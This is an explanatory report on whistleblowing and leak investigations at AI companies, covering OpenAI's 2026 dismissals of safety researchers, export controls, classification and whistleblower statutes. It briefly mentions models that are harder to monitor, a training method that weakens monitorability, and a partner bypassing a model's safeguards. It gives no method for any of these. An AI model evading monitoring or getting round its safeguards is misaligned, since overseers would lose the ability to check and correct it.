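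Each of the three described a different reason for being dismissed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but said so only aloud and gave no details of what he had said or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he added that a security guard took his badge and walked him out, and that "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that in his exit call the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and denied having shared any. The reason Wang gave was that she had accessed an executive's email.

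On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the article and say they do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on limits that several companies would accept together. That is plausible, but an investigator could hardly have relied on it. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor, so anyone looking for the source of an article on that subject would have started with him and his close colleagues.

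The letter's responses to the other charges are mostly about permission. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported the work. Korbak says he tried to follow the policies as they stood during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still writing the rules. Wang says the company gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

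Even if much of this is true, OpenAI could still be right that the three broke its rules. The letter accepts that Balesni shared materials with outsiders and that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether the materials were still sensitive after Balesni edited them. Their main disagreement is over whether the policies were clear, as OpenAI says, or still being developed, as the researchers say. The text of the policies and the dates staff received them would do much to settle this. So would records of Wang's requests to the IT department, which should exist.

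| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed the three around October 1 | Both sides | Agreed |
| OpenAI asked to see their phones and Signal chats | Press reports | Reported; the researchers' letter doesn't mention it |
| Chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages | Press reports, repeated by members of Congress | Reported |
| The three mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI | Disputed; no evidence is public |
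| One of them was the source of the September article | Nobody publicly; it was reportedly the first question of the investigation | The three deny it, and OpenAI's stated reasons don't include it |
| OpenAI punished them for their safety work | The researchers | OpenAI denies it; no document is public |

The timing made the dismissals look worse. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. About two weeks later the company's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors point out that the dismissals came two days after that. They conclude that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not itself. Their criticism of the company's secrecy is fair, since OpenAI has accused three people by name without saying what they did, but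 that secrecy doesn't show that the accusation is false. Nolan says more cautiously that OpenAI is separating authorized from unauthorized sharing with safety groups just as the industry is starting to let those groups in.

In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader strongly endorsed the three researchers' recommendations and said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers had recommended embedding outside auditors in the company, keeping models monitorable, and supporting open discussion with outside researchers under clear rules.

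On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. In all, they asked 11 sets of questions and requested answers by November 13. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response.

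Another of the lawmakers' complaints resembles the invented case. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to Constantin's description of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI didn't mention those warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Casar. Congress learned of them because somebody talked to a newspaper, which is the kind of disclosure that starts a leak investigation.

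### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose team worked on how to control future AI systems more capable than people, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner was an ally of OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK reported at the time that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

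Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also described an earlier conflict in an interview that thezvi summarizes in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. He said that in the interviews before his dismissal, the company asked him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

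This is Aschenbrenner's own account of his dismissal. If it is accurate, the employee OpenAI removed as a security risk had been asking for more security. The questions about loyalty matter more for how to run an investigation. To investigate a leak, the company needed to know what he had sent to whom, which it could establish from the document and the names of the three recipients. His opinions on safety had no bearing on that, but they would have mattered to managers deciding whether they wanted to keep him.

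In both years, OpenAI accused safety staff of sharing information with outside researchers, the staff called the sharing harmless or authorized, and the company published no details. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so even a company that enforced its rules impartially would probably dismiss them more often for improper contacts. These cases therefore don't show that OpenAI punishes people for their views. The effect on the remaining safety staff may be similar whether or not the enforcement was impartial, because they see what happened to their colleagues but not why.

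### How much investigations deter warnings

Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now end in sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. The three probably know their former colleagues' mood better than most outsiders, but they are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals.

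Two earlier counts give some idea of how openly staff were willing to speak. In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about pacing AI development. Two years earlier, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter on the right to warn did so anonymously. The comparison is imperfect because hundreds of signatures protect each signatory, and several company leaders later supported slowing down too. Far fewer names on a similar petition after October 2026 would have been some evidence of a chilling effect.

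Research on US federal employees supports the general idea. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals. This helps explain why being identifiable matters so much to people who report, but the finding covers only those who reported and can't show how many others stayed silent.

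Other studies look at how people behave when they think they are being watched. PEN America, a writers' organization, surveyed American writers in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance. About one in six said they had avoided a topic because of surveillance. The survey may overstate the effect, because people who feel strongly about surveillance are more likely to reply. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, avoided that problem in a 2016 paper by counting visits to Wikipedia articles. He found that traffic to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the revelations, although reading them was legal and nobody had been punished for it.

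None of this research covers AI companies, and it is far easier to give up reading an encyclopaedia than to give up raising a serious concern about a biological weapon. The evidence makes some chilling effect likely but doesn't show how large it would be. The effect might also harm security, because an employee who is afraid to speak openly with an authorized evaluator may say nothing, or may talk anonymously to a reporter, who has no confidentiality agreement with the company.

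### Why a company can't simply stop investigating

If companies ignored leaks whenever the suspect worked on safety, spies could pose as safety researchers to avoid investigation. RAND's warning that foreign agents may pose as advocates of transparency applies to the person receiving the leak as well as to the employee. Even if the recipient is an honest safety researcher, their phone may be poorly protected, and someone who breaks into it can read whatever employees sent.

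Trade secret law also pushes companies to act against leaks. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that knowingly tolerates leaks makes it harder to sue a rival that later uses the information.

A company lets outside evaluators look at internal records on the understanding that it knows which records they see. If employees privately send evaluators extra material, managers may respond by giving every evaluator less access. OpenAI's concern about this is reasonable, whatever the three researchers did, and the researchers ask in their own letter for clear procedures rather than for freedom to share anything with anyone.

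A good investigation would therefore still search for the source of the September article, but it would differ in who runs it, how far it reaches and what the investigators treat as suspicious.

### Safeguards and how well they would work

An independent investigator, such as an outside lawyer who answers to the board, would help most when managers have a stake in the outcome. In the invented case, the managers who left out the test result would otherwise supervise the search for the person who revealed it. At OpenAI, such an investigator could have checked Wang's requests to IT, asked Balesni's managers what they had approved, and compared Korbak's messages with the policies in force on the day he sent them. The investigator could have confirmed or rejected the charges without publishing any secrets.

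An investigator has limited independence if the company chooses them, pays them and sets the scope of the investigation. The scope probably matters most. An investigator looking for the source of one article needs to know who sent certain facts to a reporter, and doesn't need every Signal chat on a phone. Lawyers already use separate filter teams to remove privileged messages before investigators see the rest, and a company could do the same for messages to regulators. The company could also treat unrelated minor violations as if it had found them some other way, so that being searched doesn't become a punishment in itself.

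Giving written reasons would be even easier. Korbak says he received none, and the letter mentions rumours about a board-level memo that nobody had raised with the three before dismissing them. A company may have sound legal reasons not to explain a dismissal in public, but it can still tell employees the charge and listen to their answer before dismissing them.

Written lists of permitted outside contacts would address the uncertainty the researchers complained about. Each entry could state who may speak to the organization, on what subjects and through which channel. A person in Korbak's position could then cite the entry to show that a contact was permitted, and the company could cite it if he had gone beyond it. But a list can't settle what counts as sensitive within a permitted subject, which seems to be the dispute over Balesni's edited materials. It would also go out of date within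 days in a fast-moving incident, so employees would need someone who answers questions quickly and in writing, and whose answers protect them later.

Such a list could work as a ban on everyone else. A company that writes its own list can leave off its sharpest critics. That may be acceptable for research partners, but the company shouldn't be able to leave off a receiving office, an official body set up to take in disclosures and keep them secret.

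Investigators could apply a firmer rule to receiving offices and never count contact with one as a warning sign, just as raising a safety concern never counts as one. A spy gains nothing by sending secrets to an official body that guards them. A spy might file a sham report to look like a whistleblower, but the rule would protect only the contact, not the spy's other conduct.

The rule would not cover the 60 employees who talk to private safety groups, who make up most of the false alarms in the worked example. Suppose the company extended it to a written list of approved groups, and these employees then showed the remaining signs no more often than other staff. The expected number of them among the suspects would fall from 30 to 0.6, and the total number of suspects from 62 to 32. But if spies used the same exemption to hide and the team caught only 60 percent of them instead of 80, it would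 find 1.8 spies rather than 2.4. Whether the extension is worthwhile depends on how much harm a single theft would do, which could be very great for model weights. It therefore makes sense to exempt contact with receiving offices completely, and to treat contact with private groups as innocent only within agreed limits.

Government insider-threat programmes have faced the same problem. President Obama's Executive Order 13587 of 2011 required federal agencies that use classified computer networks to set up programmes for detecting insiders who might leak or steal information. The order also forbids using these programmes to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect, and an AI company could adopt almost the same wording.

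Such a rule is harder to put into practice, because a monitoring system has to recognize a protected message to ignore it. In 2014 Senator Chuck Grassley said the FBI had told congressional staff that whistleblowers would have to register to be protected from its insider-threat programme. Registering would identify whistleblowers to the employer that had promised not to look for them. It would be better for the receiving office to publish its addresses, and for software to discard records of contact with those addresses before anyone in the security team could read the records.

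Without safeguards, a search for leaks easily picks up protected reports as well. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Food and Drug Administration had secretly monitored the computers of several of its scientists, who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The agency said it was looking for leaks of companies' confidential information, which it had a duty to protect. Its software also captured the scientists' messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The same year, the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers, urged agencies to ensure that their monitoring did not interfere with protected disclosures.

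## What export controls and classification forbid an employee to say

A company can fire an employee for talking to the wrong person, and some disclosures can also break federal law. Export controls restrict what people may share with foreigners, and classification restricts who may see information the government keeps secret for national security. The drafters of these rules had weapons and military plans in mind, so it isn't obvious how the rules apply to a safety warning.

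### What counts as technology, and as releasing it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Anyone who wilfully breaks them risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the department can impose civil penalties even for honest mistakes.

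The regulations apply to speech because they cover "technology", meaning information in any form, including conversation, that is necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. A note in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes information that doesn't meet this definition. A bare test result is almost certainly not technology, because an engineer can build a model without knowing that a rival's model passed a biological test, whereas using a training method requires knowing it.

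Even information that counts as technology may not need a licence. The department keeps a list of controlled items, and unlisted technology needs a licence only in special situations, such as when it is going to an embargoed destination or is meant for a weapons-related use. The list has no general entry for methods of training AI models. Most algorithmic secrets are therefore subject to the regulations, but export law alone would not stop someone from sending them to most countries.

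An employee releases technology by discussing it with a foreign person, in speech or writing, or by letting that person inspect something that reveals it. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. Releasing technology to such a person inside the United States is a deemed export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so explaining a method to a French colleague in San Francisco counts as exporting it to France. An American who explains the same method to another American in the United States is not exporting it.

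Published information is exempt if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The exemption also covers material on its way to publication, such as a manuscript submitted to an American or foreign newspaper editor. A separate exemption for fundamental research is of little use for company secrets, because it ends once a company decides to keep the results proprietary.

### The rule on weights that nobody enforces

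In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, it required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The weights got their own entry on the control list, 4E091, which covered only closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on controlled hardware.

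On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that BIS had not specifically addressed the controls on model weights.

The rescission was still incomplete a year later. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in mid-2026 that the department had not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, and the April 2026 text still contained the provisions on weights. The government nevertheless treats the rule as rescinded, and several commentators describe it that way. An employee is unlikely to face a penalty under it today, but the department could change its enforcement policy without writing a new rule.

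### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government soon found another way to control models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, which the company had released that week, and the more capable Mythos 5. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

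The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Anthropic complained that the letter did not specify the national security concerns, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based in statute.

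People who use a model over the internet never receive its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering their prompts is therefore hard to describe as a release of technology. The essay cites the department's 2016 statement that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. It also points out that giving a foreigner in the United States object code, the form of a program that computers run, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

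The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, access to the model starts to resemble a transfer of it. That is a serious security concern, but it doesn't fit well within the existing definition of a release. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

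The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. A week later the department lifted the controls, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the department reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define what would count as either.

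The order showed that the rules for employees can change overnight through a letter they may never see. It covered the models rather than facts about them, so a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic could presumably still be told a test score but could not rerun the test. Rozenshtein notes that a control on foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

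### Five people the employee might tell

The table applies these rules to the employee in the invented case. It covers export law only, so a disclosure it lists as free may still break a contract, trade secret law or classification rules.

| Listener | Bare test result | Description of a training method | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US official** | Free | Free | Free |
| **Foreign-national colleague** | Free | Deemed export, usually without a licence | Probably a deemed export; licence unsettled |
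| **Outside evaluator with foreign staff** | Free | Free to American staff; deemed export if foreign staff receive it | Free to American staff; unsettled for foreign staff |
| **EU AI Office** | Free | Export, usually without a licence | Export; the unenforced 2025 rule generally requires a licence |
| **Journalist** | Free | Free to an American in the US; otherwise probably free if meant for publication | Free to an American in the US; otherwise unsettled |

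**A US official** is legally the easiest person to tell, assuming the official is an American in the United States. The June order apparently began with such a disclosure. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The partner was reportedly Amazon, and export law would not have stopped it from showing officials everything it had.

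An employee may tell a foreign-national colleague the score. Discussing the training method with that colleague is a deemed export, but it needs no licence for most nationalities, and people on the same team do it every day. That could change if the department listed the method or sent the company another letter. The treatment of weights is less certain because nobody enforces the 2025 rule, which classified them as technology. A lawyer might also argue that weights resemble object code, since people can't read either.

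An American outside evaluator may have staff who are not American. Explaining a method to the American director of a US organization is not an export, but if the director then explains it to a British analyst, that is a deemed export to the United Kingdom. An employee who knows the analyst will be told the method shouldn't count on the director to shield them from liability. It would be safer to give the evaluator only the score, the date and the name of the test, and let the company or the government arrange access to anything more.

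The transcripts of the biological test are riskier to disclose than the score. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers may count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The control list includes dangerous pathogens and the technology to produce them, so giving a foreign evaluator a detailed answer about making such a pathogen could require a licence.

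**The EU AI Office**, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is in Brussels, so sending it a description of a method is an ordinary export. That usually needs no licence, and export controls don't restrict sharing a result alone. American companies let the US government test their most advanced models before release under an unpublished framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether that framework prevents them from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would not automatically cover an employee's report of a test score, but a company might tell its staff that it did.

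Disclosure to **a journalist** who is an American in the United States raises no export question. For a foreign journalist, much depends on the purpose. The exemption covers a written account that the employee submits for publication, and it does not require the employer's permission. It does not cover a document that the employee provides as background on condition that the journalist not print it. Whether it covers an oral explanation is unclear, because it includes submitting "some other representation of knowledge" without specifying whether a phone call counts.

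Under the exemption for published information, an employee who gives a training method to one careful foreign expert makes an export, while one who posts it publicly online takes it outside the regulations, on a literal reading. The rule makes sense for protecting open science, but it discourages the safer kind of disclosure, because the expert could check the warning without spreading the method. The literal reading is not a safe basis for releasing stolen weights, since the theft would itself be a crime.

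### Whether reports of danger are exempt

The regulations contain no general exemption for reports of danger. The part that defines exports and releases has none, and the separate list of licence exceptions has none for whistleblowers. One exception covers some transfers to cooperating governments and to international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, but it is meant for official business.

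The closest precedent is in cybersecurity. In 2021 the Commerce Department added controls on some hacking tools and the technology behind them. Security researchers objected that such controls could stop them from warning foreign colleagues about flaws. The department therefore excluded "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. An AI company's employee might be able to report a flaw that a model found in someone's software under this exclusion. The exclusion would not cover a biological result or a training method that makes a model harder to monitor.

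A similar exclusion for AI could cover reports of dangerous capabilities to official bodies that can act on them. It would have to leave out weights and limit technical detail to what the recipient needed. Without such an exclusion, employees can ask the department for an advisory opinion on whether they need a licence. But a useful request would have to describe the technology, and the answer might come too late.

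In practice, export law may discourage warnings mainly by making employees afraid. Managers can label a file "export controlled", and few employees know enough law to question it. The label doesn't make a test score "technology" under the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the final say on what the regulations cover.

### When the government classifies a result

Classification can also cover a test result itself. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Models that score highly enough become "covered frontier models", and companies may volunteer them for government review up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

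The standards for these evaluations were still classified in August (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The administration had reportedly finished the wider framework by then but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

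The process concerns cyber capabilities, so the biological test in the invented case probably falls outside it. IAPS, a think tank, urged the government to consider biological and other dangers too, and to include models that companies use only internally. That would let officials see more of the risk but might make more of the findings secret.

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the general rules for classification. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced, and if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. Weapons of mass destruction are among the eligible subjects. A company's own test result doesn't become classified just because it is alarming. Under the rules for contractors with security clearances, information a company develops independently can be classified only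 if it incorporates classified information the company already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

What the employee may say therefore depends heavily on where the result came from:

- If the company wrote the questions and ran the test itself, the score is normally unclassified.
- If a government laboratory ran a classified test and told a few cleared employees the score, they may not repeat it to anyone without clearance and a need to know. That may include their own safety team and most of the company's directors.
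- If the company ran its own test but officials classified the report it sent them, the score may be unclassified while the contents of the report are secret. Saying that the report omits the score then reveals something about a classified document.

The last situation is the most awkward because the warning is about the omission itself. An employee who had read only the company's unclassified draft could probably describe it, but one who had read the classified version should treat even a statement about what that version leaves out as possibly secret, and take it to an official authorized to receive such complaints.

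People with clearances sign an agreement that binds them for life and covers classified information even if it is spoken or unmarked. If they break it, they can lose their clearance and often their job. Under the Espionage Act, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it can go to prison for up to ten years. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. It can also apply to people without clearances, although prosecutors have mostly used it against people who had one.

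Publication generally ends export control, but classified information stays classified even after it leaks to a newspaper, so a cleared employee may not even confirm that the story is true. An uncleared colleague who learned the same information from the company's own test could discuss it with far less risk. A company that wanted its safety staff to be able to give warnings would therefore keep dated records of its own tests, separate from anything the government supplied, and would not give everyone on the team a clearance.

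Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. It also lets people with authorized access challenge a classification they believe is improper, but they have to keep the information secret while they do.

### "Born secret" information and the *Progressive* case

The US Atomic Energy Act makes some information secret without any official deciding to classify it. Data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel are "Restricted Data" from the moment they exist, unless the government removes them from the category. People call such information "born secret". The government interprets the law as covering anyone who produces such data, whether a weapons scientist or somebody working from library books.

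The government tested that reading in *United States v. Progressive* in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, and the government asked a federal court to block publication.

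Courts almost never block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren nevertheless temporarily banned Morland's article. He reasoned that the Pentagon Papers were historical, that a specific statute covered the material in the article, and that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

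The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article.

The case shows that a judge may ban the publication of technical information, even if it was privately assembled, when the possible harm is catastrophic and a statute specifically covers the information. It is weak authority for anything broader, because one trial judge issued a preliminary order and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. It also does not cover AI, because Congress has not passed a law that makes dangerous model capabilities secret from birth. The Atomic Energy Act could still apply to a model's answer if it contained nuclear weapons design.

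The part of the case most useful for AI warnings is Warren's distinction between the policy debate and the technical details. A court would have much less reason to ban a statement that a model passed a biological test than to ban the test questions and answers, because the statement is far from a set of instructions. Weights are harder to fit into this distinction, since they can do harm and nobody can read them as an argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants any licensing system for them to include First Amendment protections.

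### Secrecy by regulation and the *MacLean* case

*Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, concerned a secret that was not classified. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed air marshals about a possible hijacking plot. It soon cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, believed this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA reversed its decision within a day or so. In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, the TSA fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information".

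The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Court held, seven to two, that a regulation does not count as "law" under this exception. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation", so "law" alone had to mean something narrower. If regulations counted, an agency could defeat the Act by writing its own secrecy rule. The government also relied on the statute behind the regulations, but the Court found that the statute only required the agency to write rules and did not itself prohibit the disclosure.

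The reasoning would matter most to federal employees who test AI models. If their agency marked an unclassified result "sensitive" under its own regulations, the marking alone would not remove the Act's protection. The Act does not protect public disclosure of a classified result, because it separately excludes information that an executive order requires to be secret. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the President could have used such an order to keep information like MacLean's secret.

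The decision helps the employee in the invented case much less, because the Act doesn't cover an AI company's staff. Whether the company may punish the employee depends on other statutes against retaliation. But when a manager says that the law forbids a disclosure, *MacLean* gives the employee a reason to ask whether the ban comes from a statute, an executive order, a regulation or only a contract.

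Export controls fall somewhere between a ban imposed by regulation and one imposed by Congress. The Commerce Department decides by regulation what needs a licence, much as the TSA decided what was sensitive, but the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, itself makes it unlawful to violate them. *MacLean* leaves open whether that is enough to make a disclosure "specifically prohibited by law" when a federal evaluator tells a foreign expert about a dangerous training method.

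## Which disclosures the law protects

Robert MacLean could rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act because he worked for the government. No federal law gives the same protection to private-sector employees in general, so an employee of an AI company depends on state laws and narrow federal ones. How much any of these laws helps the employee depends on whom it protects, what the report may be about, who may receive the report, and what confidential material the report may include.

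A company can dismiss an employee who discloses a danger or sue them for revealing its secrets. Anti-retaliation laws deal with dismissal and immunities deal with lawsuits, and an employee can easily have one protection without the other.

### California's two laws

Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for their staff. The section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken a federal, state or local law and who report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters to safety researchers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch,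 2026) points out that in states without such a clause, a company may argue that researchers who reported a problem were only doing their jobs.

The main gap is conduct that is dangerous but legal. The Institute for Law and AI describes a hypothetical company that releases a model even though the company's own tests show that the model gives extremely effective help with biological weapons after a little effort to get around its safeguards. If the release breaks no law, section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who reports it.

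SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has partly filled this gap since January 1, 2026. It bars developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. One of these is expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the invented case could well qualify. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a responsible colleague.

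SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also included contractors and unpaid advisers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law probably covers the person who ran the biological test, but not a database engineer who came across the result.

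That engineer may still benefit from SB 53 indirectly. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Section 1102.5 lets any employee report a violation of state law, including a breach of either rule. A company that ignores its own published safety policy may now be breaking California law, which was much less clear before 2026.

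Leaving out the biological test that the model passed would probably make the company's report misleading if the company presented it as a full account of those tests, but the omission might be innocent if the report covered only cyberattacks. The employee doesn't have to prove that the report was misleading to be protected, because a reasonable belief that it was is enough.

Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exclusion that many employees could overlook. An employee who gives the attorney general the score and the two versions of the report is fairly well protected, but adding a description of the training method gives the company an argument for dismissal. SB 53's section on employees has no such exclusion, but it doesn't expressly allow them to hand over documents.

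### New York's wider test

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 victims, and it covers current and former employees and individual contractors. All of them may report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and any of its members. They normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. They can skip this step in several situations, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when they reasonably expect the supervisor to conceal or destroy evidence.

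Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegality, and that New York is the exception because it also protects reports of danger. Illinois uses much the same test, according to the Institute for Law and AI, but few leading AI companies have most of their staff in either state.

The RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI, takes effect in its final form on January 1, 2027. Its transparency rules largely follow SB 53's. The act has no whistleblower section, but employees will be able to report violations of its transparency rules under section 740.

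### The federal bill and its rivals

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones, who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
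- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The bill would protect disclosures to federal regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act. Because it covers reports of security lapses, it would make employees part of the defence against theft. It would plausibly have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about espionage.

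*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but objects to the words "appropriately respond". Under that wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. In the invented case, the company could answer that it had added a filter for biology questions, and the employee would then have to prove that the filter wasn't enough. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law imposes this double burden, and they want Congress to delete the phrase.

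The bill's remedies are reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if it had not decided within 180 days. If a court counted only cash salary, double back pay might be no more than an engineer would have earned anyway. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity, so doubling the cash half would come to about $557,000. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also propose a fine of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company that takes in $5 billion.

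Many AI researchers also hold visas that depend on their employer. Gitau and colleagues propose that employees who lose their visa status through retaliation receive temporary permission to work while their complaint is pending. Without it, an employee might have to leave the country before winning the case.

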